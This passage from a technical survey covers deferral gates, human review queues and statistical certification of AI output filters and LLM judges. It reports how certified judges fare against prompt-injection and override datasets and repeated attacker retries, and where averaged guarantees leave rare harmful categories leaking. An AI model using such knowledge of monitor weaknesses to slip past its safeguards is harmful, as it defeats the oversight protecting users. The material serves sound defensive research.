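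KL-PBD's regret over T questions grows no faster than K ln(T)/γ if the accuracy at each of K confidence levels is at least γ away from the thresholds. Without such a gap, it grows no faster than √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of questions then roughly doubles the regret at most, so the average regret per question shrinks. When an accuracy is close to a threshold, it takes many reviews to tell which side it is on, but a wrong decision there adds little regret. Saketos and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have substantially better bounds in general.

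The tests of the method used school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (NuminaMath) and medical entrance exams (MedMCQA). The model answered each question 20 times, and the confidence score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The table shows regret over 100,000 questions for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

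| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain averages | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence score taken as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On MedMCQA the confidence score was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time, so trusting the score led to very high regret. On NuminaMath, however, trusting the score led to lower regret than using KL-PBD, which used many reviews for learning. A designer who already has a well-calibrated score may therefore do worse by learning from scratch.

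All these results assume that the expert is always right, because the datasets' answer keys stood in for people. A real reviewer's mistakes would also distort the labels that the gate learns from. If outputs had a true harm probability of 0.0005 and were labeled by the fallible reviewer from "Learning when to defer", who wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable outputs, the gate would learn a harm rate of about 2%, roughly 40 times too high. It would then defer or block outputs that it should release.

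### Content review on a crowded platform

Social media platforms have the same problem on a much larger scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. In their model, a classifier immediately decides whether to keep or remove each post, and separately decides whether to send it for review. Platforms typically send a post for review if its expected harm lies between two fixed thresholds.

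Such thresholds don't account for changes in the backlog or in the number of reviewers at work. Lykouris and Weng point out another weakness, that borderline posts aren't always the ones most worth reviewing. Suppose every post of one type does 0.1 units of harm. Among posts of another type, nine in ten do 1 unit of good and the other one does 5 units of harm, so the average post does 0.4 units of good. The first type is closer to the boundary, but reviewing it adds nothing because the platform can remove all of those posts. Reviewing the second type prevents an average of 0.5 units of harm per post, because it catches the harmful tenth.

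One content moderation rule sends a post for human review when a weighted estimate of the loss that review would avoid exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. If people can view a post for up to ℓ periods, relying on the classifier alone or on reviewers alone can produce an average regret proportional to ℓ. With this rule, average regret grows only with √ℓ.

When the harm from each type of post is unknown, Lykouris and Weng start with an optimistic estimate of the benefit of review. This sends more posts to people, as KL-PBD's pessimism about the model does. They show that optimism alone is not enough, because a label also improves later decisions to keep or remove similar posts. Their method therefore also selects posts one at a time for the value of their labels and moves them to the front of the queue. KL-PBD does not need this step, because its labels affect only whether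 the gate defers, not the model's answer.

### Dividing cases among reviewers

A fixed penalty for deferring to each reviewer can limit workloads. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that this fails when people take days off or work different shifts, because a penalty set during training cannot reflect who is available on a given day. Their method estimates each expert's chance of being right on each case, then assigns cases to minimise the expected cost of errors within everyone's current workload limits. Training requires only one expert's verdict per case. In simulated fraud detection with nine synthetic analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

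Changes in reviewers' availability also weaken the case for joint training, which lets the classifier do badly on the cases it would defer to reviewers. When the reviewers are away, the classifier has to decide those cases itself.

A gate that handles outputs as they arrive can instead apply a penalty for using each reviewer's time. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) fix the long-run share of cases that each person or model should receive. They prove that the best rule gives each case to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting this penalty, called a *shadow price*, which is higher for those whose time is scarcer.

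The right penalties are not known in advance, so their method sets them from a running count of how far each agent is above its target share of cases. For a chemist with a target of 10%, the count rises by 0.9 with each case she receives and falls by 0.1 with each case that goes elsewhere, but never drops below zero. If her penalty is 0.05 times the count, three cases in a row raise it from zero to 0.135. While the model's penalty is zero, she then receives another case only if she is at least 13.5 percentage points more likely than the model to be right.

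This controls the chemist's average share of cases, so a busy hour can still create a backlog. The method also assumes that the correct answer becomes known after every decision, which removes the problem of selective feedback.

In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) choose the number of reviewers together with how much content an initial filter clears without review, weighing wages and delays against the filter's mistakes. They also select classifiers by the resulting queueing cost, because models with similar predictive accuracy can lead to very different costs.

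### Tired reviewers

People's accuracy can fall as they work through a queue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings.

A similar decline could shrink a gate's deferral band by more than half. Suppose a reviewer misses 22% of harmful outputs at the start of a session and 34% by the end, and never blocks an acceptable one. With L = 1,000, F = 1 and D = 0.5, the formulas for a fallible reviewer give a deferral band from about 0.00064 to 0.0023 at the start and from about 0.00076 to 0.0015 at the end.

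Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train *FALCON*, a deferral rule that accounts for how many cases the reviewer has already handled. The training maximises accuracy while keeping the share of deferred cases within set limits. The simulated reviewers improve over the first few cases and then decline along an S-shaped curve. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, when reviewers tired in the same way in training and testing. Each figure is the accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

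| Reviewer's pattern | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Little fatigue | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

The gain is small when reviewers barely tire. The simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that reviewers don't recover during a session, so the gains with real people could be quite different. Limiting the number of cases per shift would be a simpler way to address reviewer fatigue.

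Reviewers may also judge differently if they can see the model's verdict. Alves and colleagues account for this by letting their estimate of each expert's accuracy depend on the model's score when the experts can see it. A designer can measure the effect by hiding the score on a random sample of cases and comparing the reviewers' error rates with and without it. If reviewers tend to copy the score, their labels will seem to confirm the gate's mistakes, and a gate that learns from those labels will repeat them.

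### A small model, a large model and a person

A larger model between the first model and the reviewers can reduce the number of cases people review. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested such a chain on multiple-choice questions. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered first. If its estimated chance of being right was too low, a version with 8 billion parameters answered instead. At either stage, the chain passed the question to a person if the standard deviation of this estimate was too high. The test penalized asking a person a tenth as much as making an error. The chain adjusted its thresholds using labels only from the questions that reached a person.

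Over 1,000 questions, the chain had a lower total cost than either model used alone with the option of asking a person. This held on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, and on MedMCQA. There was no clear gain on MedQA, which contains questions from US medical board exams.

Fanconi and van der Schaar suggest that poor confidence estimates caused the weak result on MedQA. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the full chain helped on MedMCQA even though, in a separate test, choosing between the two models by confidence gave no clear benefit on either medical dataset.

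The chain's last step also departs from the cost-based rule. It releases the larger model's answer whenever the estimated chance that the answer is right is precise enough, even if that chance is low. For example, the chain would release an answer with a precisely estimated 60% chance of being right, even though its expected error cost is 0.4 and the cost of asking a person is 0.1.

The chain also assigns a fixed loss to asking a person. With a queue, that loss rises with the backlog while the loss for asking the larger model stays roughly constant, so more cases should stop at the larger model. In the earlier example with a chemist and a stronger model, the chemist was the best choice only in a narrow range of harm probabilities. If a backlog raises the loss for the chemist's review from 0.5 to more than about 0.53, the gate should stop using the chemist.

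### What the user receives in the meantime

The loss from waiting depends on what the user has while the reviewer decides. The gate can withhold the output and show a notice that a person is checking it. It can provide a weaker model's answer in the meantime, which reduces the loss. It can also release the output provisionally and withdraw it if the reviewer objects.

Provisional release makes more sense for public posts than for a chatbot's answers. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a post that the classifier has kept stays visible while it waits for review. A harmful post gathers views during that time, but removing it after an hour still prevents all later views. But a user who asks a chatbot for a synthesis route can copy it in seconds, so withdrawing it an hour later achieves very little. The gate should withhold such outputs until the reviewer has decided.

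When content stays visible while it awaits review, the order of review matters. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one text post and one video arrive each period and the reviewer has time for only one. An unreviewed text post costs 2 in each of five periods. An unreviewed video costs 3 in its first period and then, with equal probability, either nothing or 6 in each of the next four.

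Under common rules, the reviewer always takes the new video, because its current cost and its expected total cost are both higher than the text post's. Every text post then goes unreviewed, at a cost of 10 per period. The average cost falls to 8 if the reviewer waits one period to see whether the video spreads, then takes the previous video if it has spread and the new text post if it has not. In simulations with real viewing data from YouTube and synthetic probabilities of a violation, a method based on this idea needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to prevent the same number of harmful views.

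Delaying review of a withheld output does harm only if the output is acceptable, so the expected loss from waiting is proportional to 1 − p, rather than to p as it is for visible posts. All else being equal, reviewers should start with the visible posts most likely to be harmful and the withheld outputs most likely to be acceptable.

Some users will also give up before the review is finished. If half of all users do, deferring an acceptable output incurs, on average, half the loss of a false block plus the loss from the review. With F = 1 for a false block and a loss of 0.5 for a review, deferring then never has a lower expected loss than blocking the output immediately.

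## Certifying a leak rate from a finite sample

A gate can catch every harmful output in a test and still leak in use. A gate that misses a fraction r of harmful outputs has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of catching all of n randomly chosen ones. A gate with a 1% leak rate therefore has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 harmful outputs. That chance first drops below 5% at 299 outputs, so certifying a leak rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 harmful examples, with no misses. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes at least 2,995.

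Here, 95% confidence means that a gate with a leak rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. To certify a leak rate below 1%, the designer needs 473 examples if the gate misses one, 628 if it misses two and 913 if it misses four.

Harmful examples are hard to collect. At a base rate of one in 10,000, finding 299 in random traffic requires labelling about three million outputs. Designers often use attacks written by testers or other models instead, but the certificate then covers that mixture of attacks and not the harmful outputs that ordinary users elicit. Every method in this section assumes that future outputs resemble the calibration set, the labelled examples held back to choose or certify a threshold. The section "Keeping the guarantee when traffic changes" covers cases where they don't.

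### One fixed threshold

The exact binomial bound, or *Clopper–Pearson bound*, gives an upper limit on the leak rate from a count of misses. For k misses among n harmful examples, the 95% bound is the leak rate at which a gate would have a 5% chance of missing k or fewer. With 999 examples, four misses give a bound of about 0.91% and five give about 1.05%. A designer can therefore certify a leak rate of at most 1% only if the gate misses no more than four of the 999 examples.

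This bound applies to a threshold the designer chose before looking at the sample. A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps one that looks good tends to pick one that was lucky on that sample, as happened in Li and colleagues' simulations.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* uses the sample to choose the threshold and allows for having done so. Given n harmful calibration outputs and a target leak rate of α, it takes the most permissive threshold for which

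(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next harmful output as a miss.

To prove this, let k be the largest whole number that is at most α(n + 1). The rule sets the threshold at the kth-lowest calibration score, so at most k − 1 calibration outputs score below it. A new harmful output leaks only if it also scores below the threshold, which would put it among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. If the outputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

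The proof does not require a good score. A gate with a useless score also meets the target, but it has to block almost every output to do so.

With 999 harmful examples and a 1% target, the conformal rule allows nine misses and the binomial bound allows four. The conformal rule allows more because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. The gate chosen from any particular calibration set may therefore leak more than α.

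The size of the difference depends on the sample size. For a score without ties, the true leak rate varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution. The conformal guarantee controls only the mean of that distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out. The table compares the two rules when the designer uses each to choose the most permissive threshold it allows.

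| Rule, with 999 harmful examples | Misses allowed | Average true leak rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 1% target | 9 | 1% | about 46% |
| Binomial, 1% limit at 95% confidence | 4 | 0.5% | about 3% |

With the conformal rule, about one calibration in 20 gives a true leak rate above 1.57%. A company that calibrates 100 gates separately can expect their average leak rate to be at most 1%, even though nearly half of them exceed 1%. If a company calibrates a single gate and uses it for a year, the binomial rule is better because no other gates would offset a bad calibration.

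The conformal rule is useful when data are scarce because it can certify a 1% average leak rate from 99 harmful examples with no misses, a third of the number the binomial bound needs. With fewer than 99 examples, even a test with no misses does not meet the target, so the gate has to block everything.

The method also covers losses other than leaks, as long as they lie between 0 and 1 and never rise when the gate becomes stricter. The rule is then

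[n/(n + 1)] × average calibration loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal bounds to a gate that checks a model's claims as the model streams its answer. A designer can choose the gate's settings and get a bound on the safety risk, or choose a target risk and get settings that meet it.

### Testing many settings

Suppose a designer has 20 candidate gates, all with leak rates just above 1%. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing a binomial test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to search many settings without this problem.

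For each setting, the designer tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. The test produces a *p-value*, which for a leak rate is the chance that a gate leaking exactly α would miss as few of the examples as the tested gate did, or fewer. The designer certifies the setting if the p-value is low enough. The chance of certifying even one setting whose risk exceeds α must stay below a chosen level, δ. There are two common ways to ensure this.

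The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of settings. With 20 settings and δ = 5%, each p-value has to be below 0.25%. Certifying a 1% leak rate with no misses then takes 597 harmful examples instead of 299.

*Fixed sequence testing* avoids this increase. The designer orders the settings before seeing the calibration results, usually from strictest to most permissive. The designer then tests each setting at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. To certify any bad setting, the procedure would have to pass the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This is why the binomial rule in the table could use the data to choose a threshold without a correction.

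The designer can then use any of the certified settings, such as the one with the fewest false blocks, without weakening the guarantee. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

Learn then Test also works when risk does not move steadily in one direction. Selective risk can fall when a gate decides more cases, as in the earlier example with four answers. The conformal proof doesn't cover such losses, though *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extend the approach to them. Learn then Test also suits a gate with two thresholds and a fallible reviewer, because the gate's leak rate depends on both thresholds. To certify that rate, the designer needs the reviewer's verdicts on the calibration outputs.

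The same kind of test can limit how often a gate defers. Pona and colleagues used it to set the threshold in their cascade for high-stakes inputs, so that the share sent to the larger model stays within a budget with high probability.

The number of examples a designer needs depends heavily on the statistical bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, adds a margin of √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)] to the measured rate. Certifying a 1% leak rate at 95% confidence with no misses would take 14,979 examples, fifty times as many as the exact binomial bound requires. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of 716 configurations, Bernstein's inequality 72, and the tightest method 80. No bound could make up for a model that was wrong too often, and on one set of factual questions with an 80% error rate, no configuration met even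 a 20% risk target.

### Certifying a judge that gives no score

A prompted judge may return only "block" or "allow", which leaves no threshold to adjust. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods, CPS and CRISP, that instead search for a system prompt that makes the judge's miss rate low enough to certify.

CPS uses training data to write 20 candidate prompts, then tests them on a separate certification set. It calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for each prompt with a Bonferroni correction, keeps the prompts whose bounds are below α, and picks the one that wrongly blocks the fewest acceptable cases. If the overall failure level is 10%, the correction gives each prompt a level of 0.5%.

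CRISP writes new prompts in response to earlier test results. In each round, a model rewrites one certified prompt to reduce false blocks and one uncertified prompt to catch more attacks. Reusing the certification set in this way could fit the prompts to its quirks, so CRISP limits what the search learns from it:

1. It calculates a bound from the training data and rejects the prompt if that already exceeds α, without consulting the certification set.
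2. Otherwise, it calculates a bound from the certification set. If this is lower than the training bound, the search learns only the training bound.
3. If it is not lower, the search receives a rounded estimate with a safety margin, and the check uses up part of a limited budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

Jawad and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets. The two input datasets are BIPIA, which contains outside text with hidden instructions, and Deepset, which contains user prompts that try to override the system's instructions. The other two involve outputs, which a judge checks for leaks of a confidential system prompt or of private personal data. The table shows test results with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. Each pair gives the share of violations missed and the share of acceptable cases blocked.

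| Dataset | Target miss rate | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (inputs) | 10% | none certified | 1%, 22% |
| BIPIA (inputs) | 20% | none certified | 14%, 15% |
| BIPIA (inputs) | 30% | 17%, 14% | 18%, 11% |
| Deepset (inputs) | 10% | none certified | 4%, 6% |
| Deepset (inputs) | 20% | 9%, 1% | 5%, 1% |
| Deepset (inputs) | 30% | 15%, 0% | 9%, 0% |
| System prompts (outputs) | 30% | 21%, 22% | 8%, 40% |
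| Personal data (outputs) | 30% | 15%, 3% | 22%, 4% |

Every certified prompt met its target on the test data. Across both judges, CPS certified nothing in four of the 12 settings that involved inputs, while CRISP certified a prompt in all 12. When no prompt passes, the methods return none, and the designer has to collect more examples, write better prompts, accept a higher target or do without a certificate.

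A small sample can cause such a failure even if the prompts are good. For CPS to certify a 10% miss rate, a prompt could miss at most about 67 of the 903 attacks in BIPIA's certification set (7.4%), but only five of the 149 in Deepset's (3.4%). The set for leaked system prompts had 140 violations, so even a prompt that missed none could not be certified at a miss rate below about 3.7%.

On the two output tasks, for each certified prompt, some prompt from a standard optimiser did at least as well on both kinds of error. The certified prompts come with a guarantee, but a designer could also get one by choosing a standard prompt in advance and certifying it with a single binomial test, which needs no correction for multiple candidates.

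The guarantee about false blocks is also weak. With 138 acceptable outputs in the system-prompt task, CPS guarantees only that its chosen prompt's false-block rate is within about 29 percentage points of the best certified prompt's, at a 10% failure level.

One test result under the target could be luck, so Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 random divisions of the BIPIA data. At a 20% target, CRISP found a certified prompt in 49 divisions, and all 49 prompts met the target on test data. At a 30% target, it found one in all 50, and all of them met the target. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets, so the certificates were considerably more conservative than necessary.

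The certificate covers a single attempt per attack. In a separate test, Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 variations of each of 30 attacks. Prompts from two ordinary optimisers eventually let 80% of the attacks through. The CRISP prompt certified at 10% let through at most two of the 30 (7%). This is a large improvement, but with only 30 attacks, the 95% binomial upper bound for two misses is about 20%.

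### Certified answers and certified judges

A question-answering model can use the same methods to decide when to say "I don't know". In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) sampled ten extra responses to each question and counted how many agreed with the model's main answer. The model abstained if the count was below a threshold set by conformal risk control. The loss was 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention, so the guarantee limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer.

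*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses a similar rule that needs only one response per problem. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% target, at most 18 wrong answers may pass, and the average risk on a new problem is at most 19/301, or 6.31%. Both percentages are for wrong answers that pass as a share of all problems, whereas a gate's leak rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, so the two kinds of target are not comparable.

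Agreement between responses cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. The guarantee still holds, because such errors also appear in the calibration set and raise the threshold. The higher threshold causes more abstention, including on questions that the model would have answered correctly. In tests with Gemini Pro, the agreement score led to fewer abstentions than a score based on token probabilities when answers were long, and to about as many when they were short.

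Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also considered how to get a high-probability guarantee from the conformal average. The simplest argument, Markov's inequality, gives a very weak bound. If the average error rate is 1%, it implies only that the true rate is below 20% with 95% confidence. Splitting the calibration data into three parts and using the strictest of the three thresholds lowers this bound to about 2.7%. Meeting the original target with that method would have required too many abstentions, so they used direct upper bounds on the error rate in their experiments instead.

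A certificate depends on accurate labels. Checking long answers by hand is slow, so the researchers used a language model to decide whether each answer matched the correct one. They set its threshold so that it wrongly accepted only four of 100 hand-checked answers. By the conformal rule, the true error rate could then, on average, exceed the measured rate by up to (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5 percentage points. A grader like this could not support a 1% guarantee. For a gate, the worst labelling errors occur on harmful outputs that both the labeller and the gate accept, because these outputs never enter the harmful calibration set.

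*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) certified a cascade of language models that judge which of two texts is better. Mistral-7B judges first and passes uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which can pass them to GPT-4 Turbo. If none is confident enough, the cascade abstains. Fixed sequence testing on about 500 labelled cases sets the models' confidence thresholds so that, with 90% statistical confidence, the verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate.

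To estimate a judge's confidence, they showed it sample verdicts from several people, one person at a time, and averaged its answers. This roughly halved GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error. The next table shows how often different methods met the target of 90% agreement on summaries and 85% on chatbot answers over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Summaries decided | Target met | Chatbot answers decided | Target met |
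|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, trusting its confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold set by measured agreement | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Certified cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Choosing a threshold that just met the target on the calibration data worked about half the time, consistent with the 46% figure in the earlier comparison. The certified cascade decided about as many cases and met its target about 91% of the time.

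The cases on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people. On chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases it decided. A single human reviewer given the abstained cases would therefore still disagree with the majority fairly often.

### Two thresholds for medical summaries

A gate can send parts of an output to a person to check, instead of deferring the whole output. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for medical summaries written by a language model. The system marks summary sentences that the patient's record may not support, and sentences in the record that the summary may have wrongly left out. A clinician then checks the marked sentences.

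Conformal risk control sets the threshold for marking sentences as unsupported. The loss is 1 if the summary contains any unsupported sentence the system failed to mark, so the guarantee applies to whole documents.

The system marks a sentence in the record as an omission only if it passes two thresholds, one for importance and one for being absent from the summary. Setting the thresholds one at a time can break the guarantee. Suppose the system may miss at most 15% of omissions, and the importance threshold misses 10%. If the other threshold then misses 10% of the remaining omissions, the system misses 19% in total.

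Bedi and colleagues therefore used Learn then Test to test 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the pairs that mark the most sentences. The system uses the certified pair that marks the fewest sentences in the calibration documents. If no pair passes, it marks the entire record. Certifying a 15% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 19 documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%. A Bonferroni correction for 441 pairs would raise the minimum to 56.

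On five sets of medical texts, the average error stayed below 15% for both tasks. The table gives results for three of the sets, averaged over 100 random splits.

| Dataset | Summaries with an unmarked unsupported sentence | Summary sentences marked | Average share of omissions left unmarked | Record sentences marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
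| Chest X-ray reports | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Private discharge records | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The guarantee on omissions requires a lot of review for long records. On the discharge records, a clinician would have to check about 236 sentences per document, nearly two thirds of the record. Omission error rates are well below 15%, partly because the guarantee has to hold with 95% confidence and not just on average.

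GPT-5's labels define what counts as an error here. Its labels for omissions agreed with clinicians' labels slightly less than two clinicians' labels agreed with each other. On 46 documents labelled by clinicians, the system marked 88% of the unsupported sentences the clinicians had found.

Marking an error also does not ensure that a clinician acts on it. In 75 trial reviews, the system raised the share of omissions covered during review from 50.4% to 79.0% without adding time, but the share that clinicians themselves detected rose only to 60.3%.

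### Average and worst-case guarantees

The guarantees so far apply to an average over all harmful cases, so a gate can meet them and still fail completely on a rare category. If 1% of harmful outputs are nerve-agent recipes, a gate could release every one of them and still have a leak rate of 1%. Certifying a 1% leak rate for nerve-agent recipes alone would take at least 299 examples of such recipes.

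Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, tested a gate on requests for access to protected resources, using an artificial policy. Conformal calibration set the gate to grant at most 5% of the requests that the policy refuses. It met this target, granting 4.72%. But it granted 4.58% of the requests on a list that it should always refuse, and 39.1% of the small group of other unsafe requests. (The sizes of the two groups imply an overall rate nearer 6%, so the breakdown is approximate.) With a target of 0.5%, the gate still granted 0.37% of the requests on the list.

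A fixed rule that refuses everything on the list brings the 4.58% to zero, but it leaves the 39.1% unchanged. Such rules can also be wrong. When the researchers and three language models wrote refusal rules from the text of five public access policies, between 50% and 70% of the rules that transcribed an explicit restriction also refused something the policy allowed. Unchecked, the full sets of rules would have withheld 16% to 78% of all permitted access. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati could find these mistakes by checking every possible request, but a designer cannot check every possible output of a language model.

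Worst-case verification checks whether a gate misses anything within a defined region. *Beyond Red-Teaming* applies it to three classifiers trained to detect toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The method draws a box around each classifier's activations for known harmful examples. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, as a linear probe does, so the lowest score in the box is at a corner that is easy to calculate.

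For example, suppose two activations have weights of 2 and −1. The first ranges from 1 to 3 in the box and the second from 0 to 4. At the centre, the weighted sum is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, which the classifier converts to a score of 0.88. At the worst corner, it is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, for a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would pass the centre but fail the test for the box.

Every box failed this test for all three classifiers, including the Llama classifier, which had caught all 100 harmful examples in an ordinary test. It caught them all because the researchers had set its threshold at the lowest score among them. By the conformal rule, that threshold certifies only an average leak rate of 1/101, or about 1%, and only for similar examples. Some of the 10,000 harmful examples used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the classifier's threshold of 0.80, so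 any box around them had to fail.

When a box fails the test, the result is less informative if the box is large, because its worst corner may be a combination of activations that no text produces. The method cannot turn that corner back into words. For Llama, a single box also covered only 23% of new harmful examples, so even a successful test would not have applied to most of them. The method checks only the last layer, so it cannot guarantee that harmful text will produce activations inside the box.

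*Beyond Red-Teaming* also replaces the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the harmful activations. At the thresholds that best balanced the two error rates, the classifiers caught an estimated 90% of harmful cases for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These are again averages, and they depend on how well the fitted distributions match real activations. The Llama estimate is hard to reconcile with the classifier's perfect score on 100 test examples, which would be extremely unlikely if it missed a fifth of similar cases.

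## Keeping the guarantee when traffic changes

A certificate applies to outputs like those in the calibration set, but traffic changes. A launch abroad brings new users, attackers change their methods, and companies rewrite their policies. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases a designer used to set the gate and the cases it receives in use. The right correction depends on whether the change is in how common harmful outputs are, which kinds of output appear, or what counts as harmful.

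### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a wave of attacks raises the share of harmful outputs from 0.1% to 1%. Harmful outputs still look like earlier harmful ones, and acceptable outputs still look like earlier acceptable ones. One multiplication then corrects every harm probability:

new odds of harm = old odds of harm × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Here the base-rate odds rise by a factor of about 10.1. For an output with p = 0.01, the odds therefore rise from 0.0101 to about 0.102, so p is now about 0.09.

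The thresholds on the harm probability stay at 0.0005 and 0.5. But if the designer keeps using the uncorrected score, the thresholds on that score have to fall to about 0.00005 and 0.09.

When the share of outputs that are harmful rises tenfold, the certified leak rate still holds because it is measured only over harmful outputs, though the number of leaks at a fixed threshold also rises tenfold. A cap on leaks as a share of all outputs no longer holds, because that share is the base rate times the leak rate. For example, a gate that leaks 10% of harmful outputs meets a cap of 0.01% when one output in 1,000 is harmful. When one in 100 is harmful, it leaks 0.1% of all outputs, ten times the cap. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two measures for a gate on AI agents' tool calls.

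A designer can estimate the new base rate without labels, from the share of outputs that the gate blocks:

base rate = (share blocked − false-block rate) / (1 − leak rate − false-block rate)

The chemistry assistant's original gate blocks 0.109% of outputs. If that rises to 0.19%, the formula gives a base rate of one in 1,000, ten times the old one. However, a rise in the false-block rate from 0.1% to 0.11% would double the estimate even if no more outputs were harmful. Labeling the thousand or so outputs that the gate blocks each day is a safer way to estimate the base rate. If 900 of those blocks are correct instead of 90, and the leak rate has not changed, the base rate has risen tenfold.

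### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose the calibration set contains 1,000 harmful outputs, 900 in English and 100 in other languages. The gate misses nine of the English ones (1%) and ten of the others (10%), for a leak rate of 1.9%. If the product then launches abroad and half of all harmful outputs are in other languages, the leak rate rises to 5.5%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for such a change. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to how many times more common that kind of case is in the new traffic than in the old. (This is also a likelihood ratio, but it compares new cases with old ones instead of harmful with acceptable.) The English outputs get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the others a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted misses add up to 55 out of a total weight of 1,000,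 which is the correct 5.5%. The rule for conformal risk control becomes

(weighted misses + weight of the new output) / (total weight + weight of the new output) ≤ target leak rate

Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few examples have a large influence on it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example it is 360, so the 1,000 weighted examples give an estimate about as precise as 360 unweighted ones would.

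Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on NASA measurements of aerofoil noise, using predicted ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they changed the mix of test cases, the ordinary method's ranges contained it only 82.2% of the time. Using the correct weights raised this to 90.8%, though the rate varied more from trial to trial.

The weighted guarantee is again an average over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of cases becomes about 21 times as common and the rest hardly change. Any high-confidence bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Certifying a 1% leak rate for a gate with no misses would take about 6,300 harmful examples instead of 299.

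In practice, the designer has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier puts the odds that an output is new at five to one, that output's weight is 5. This method requires many new outputs, but they don't need to be labeled for harm.

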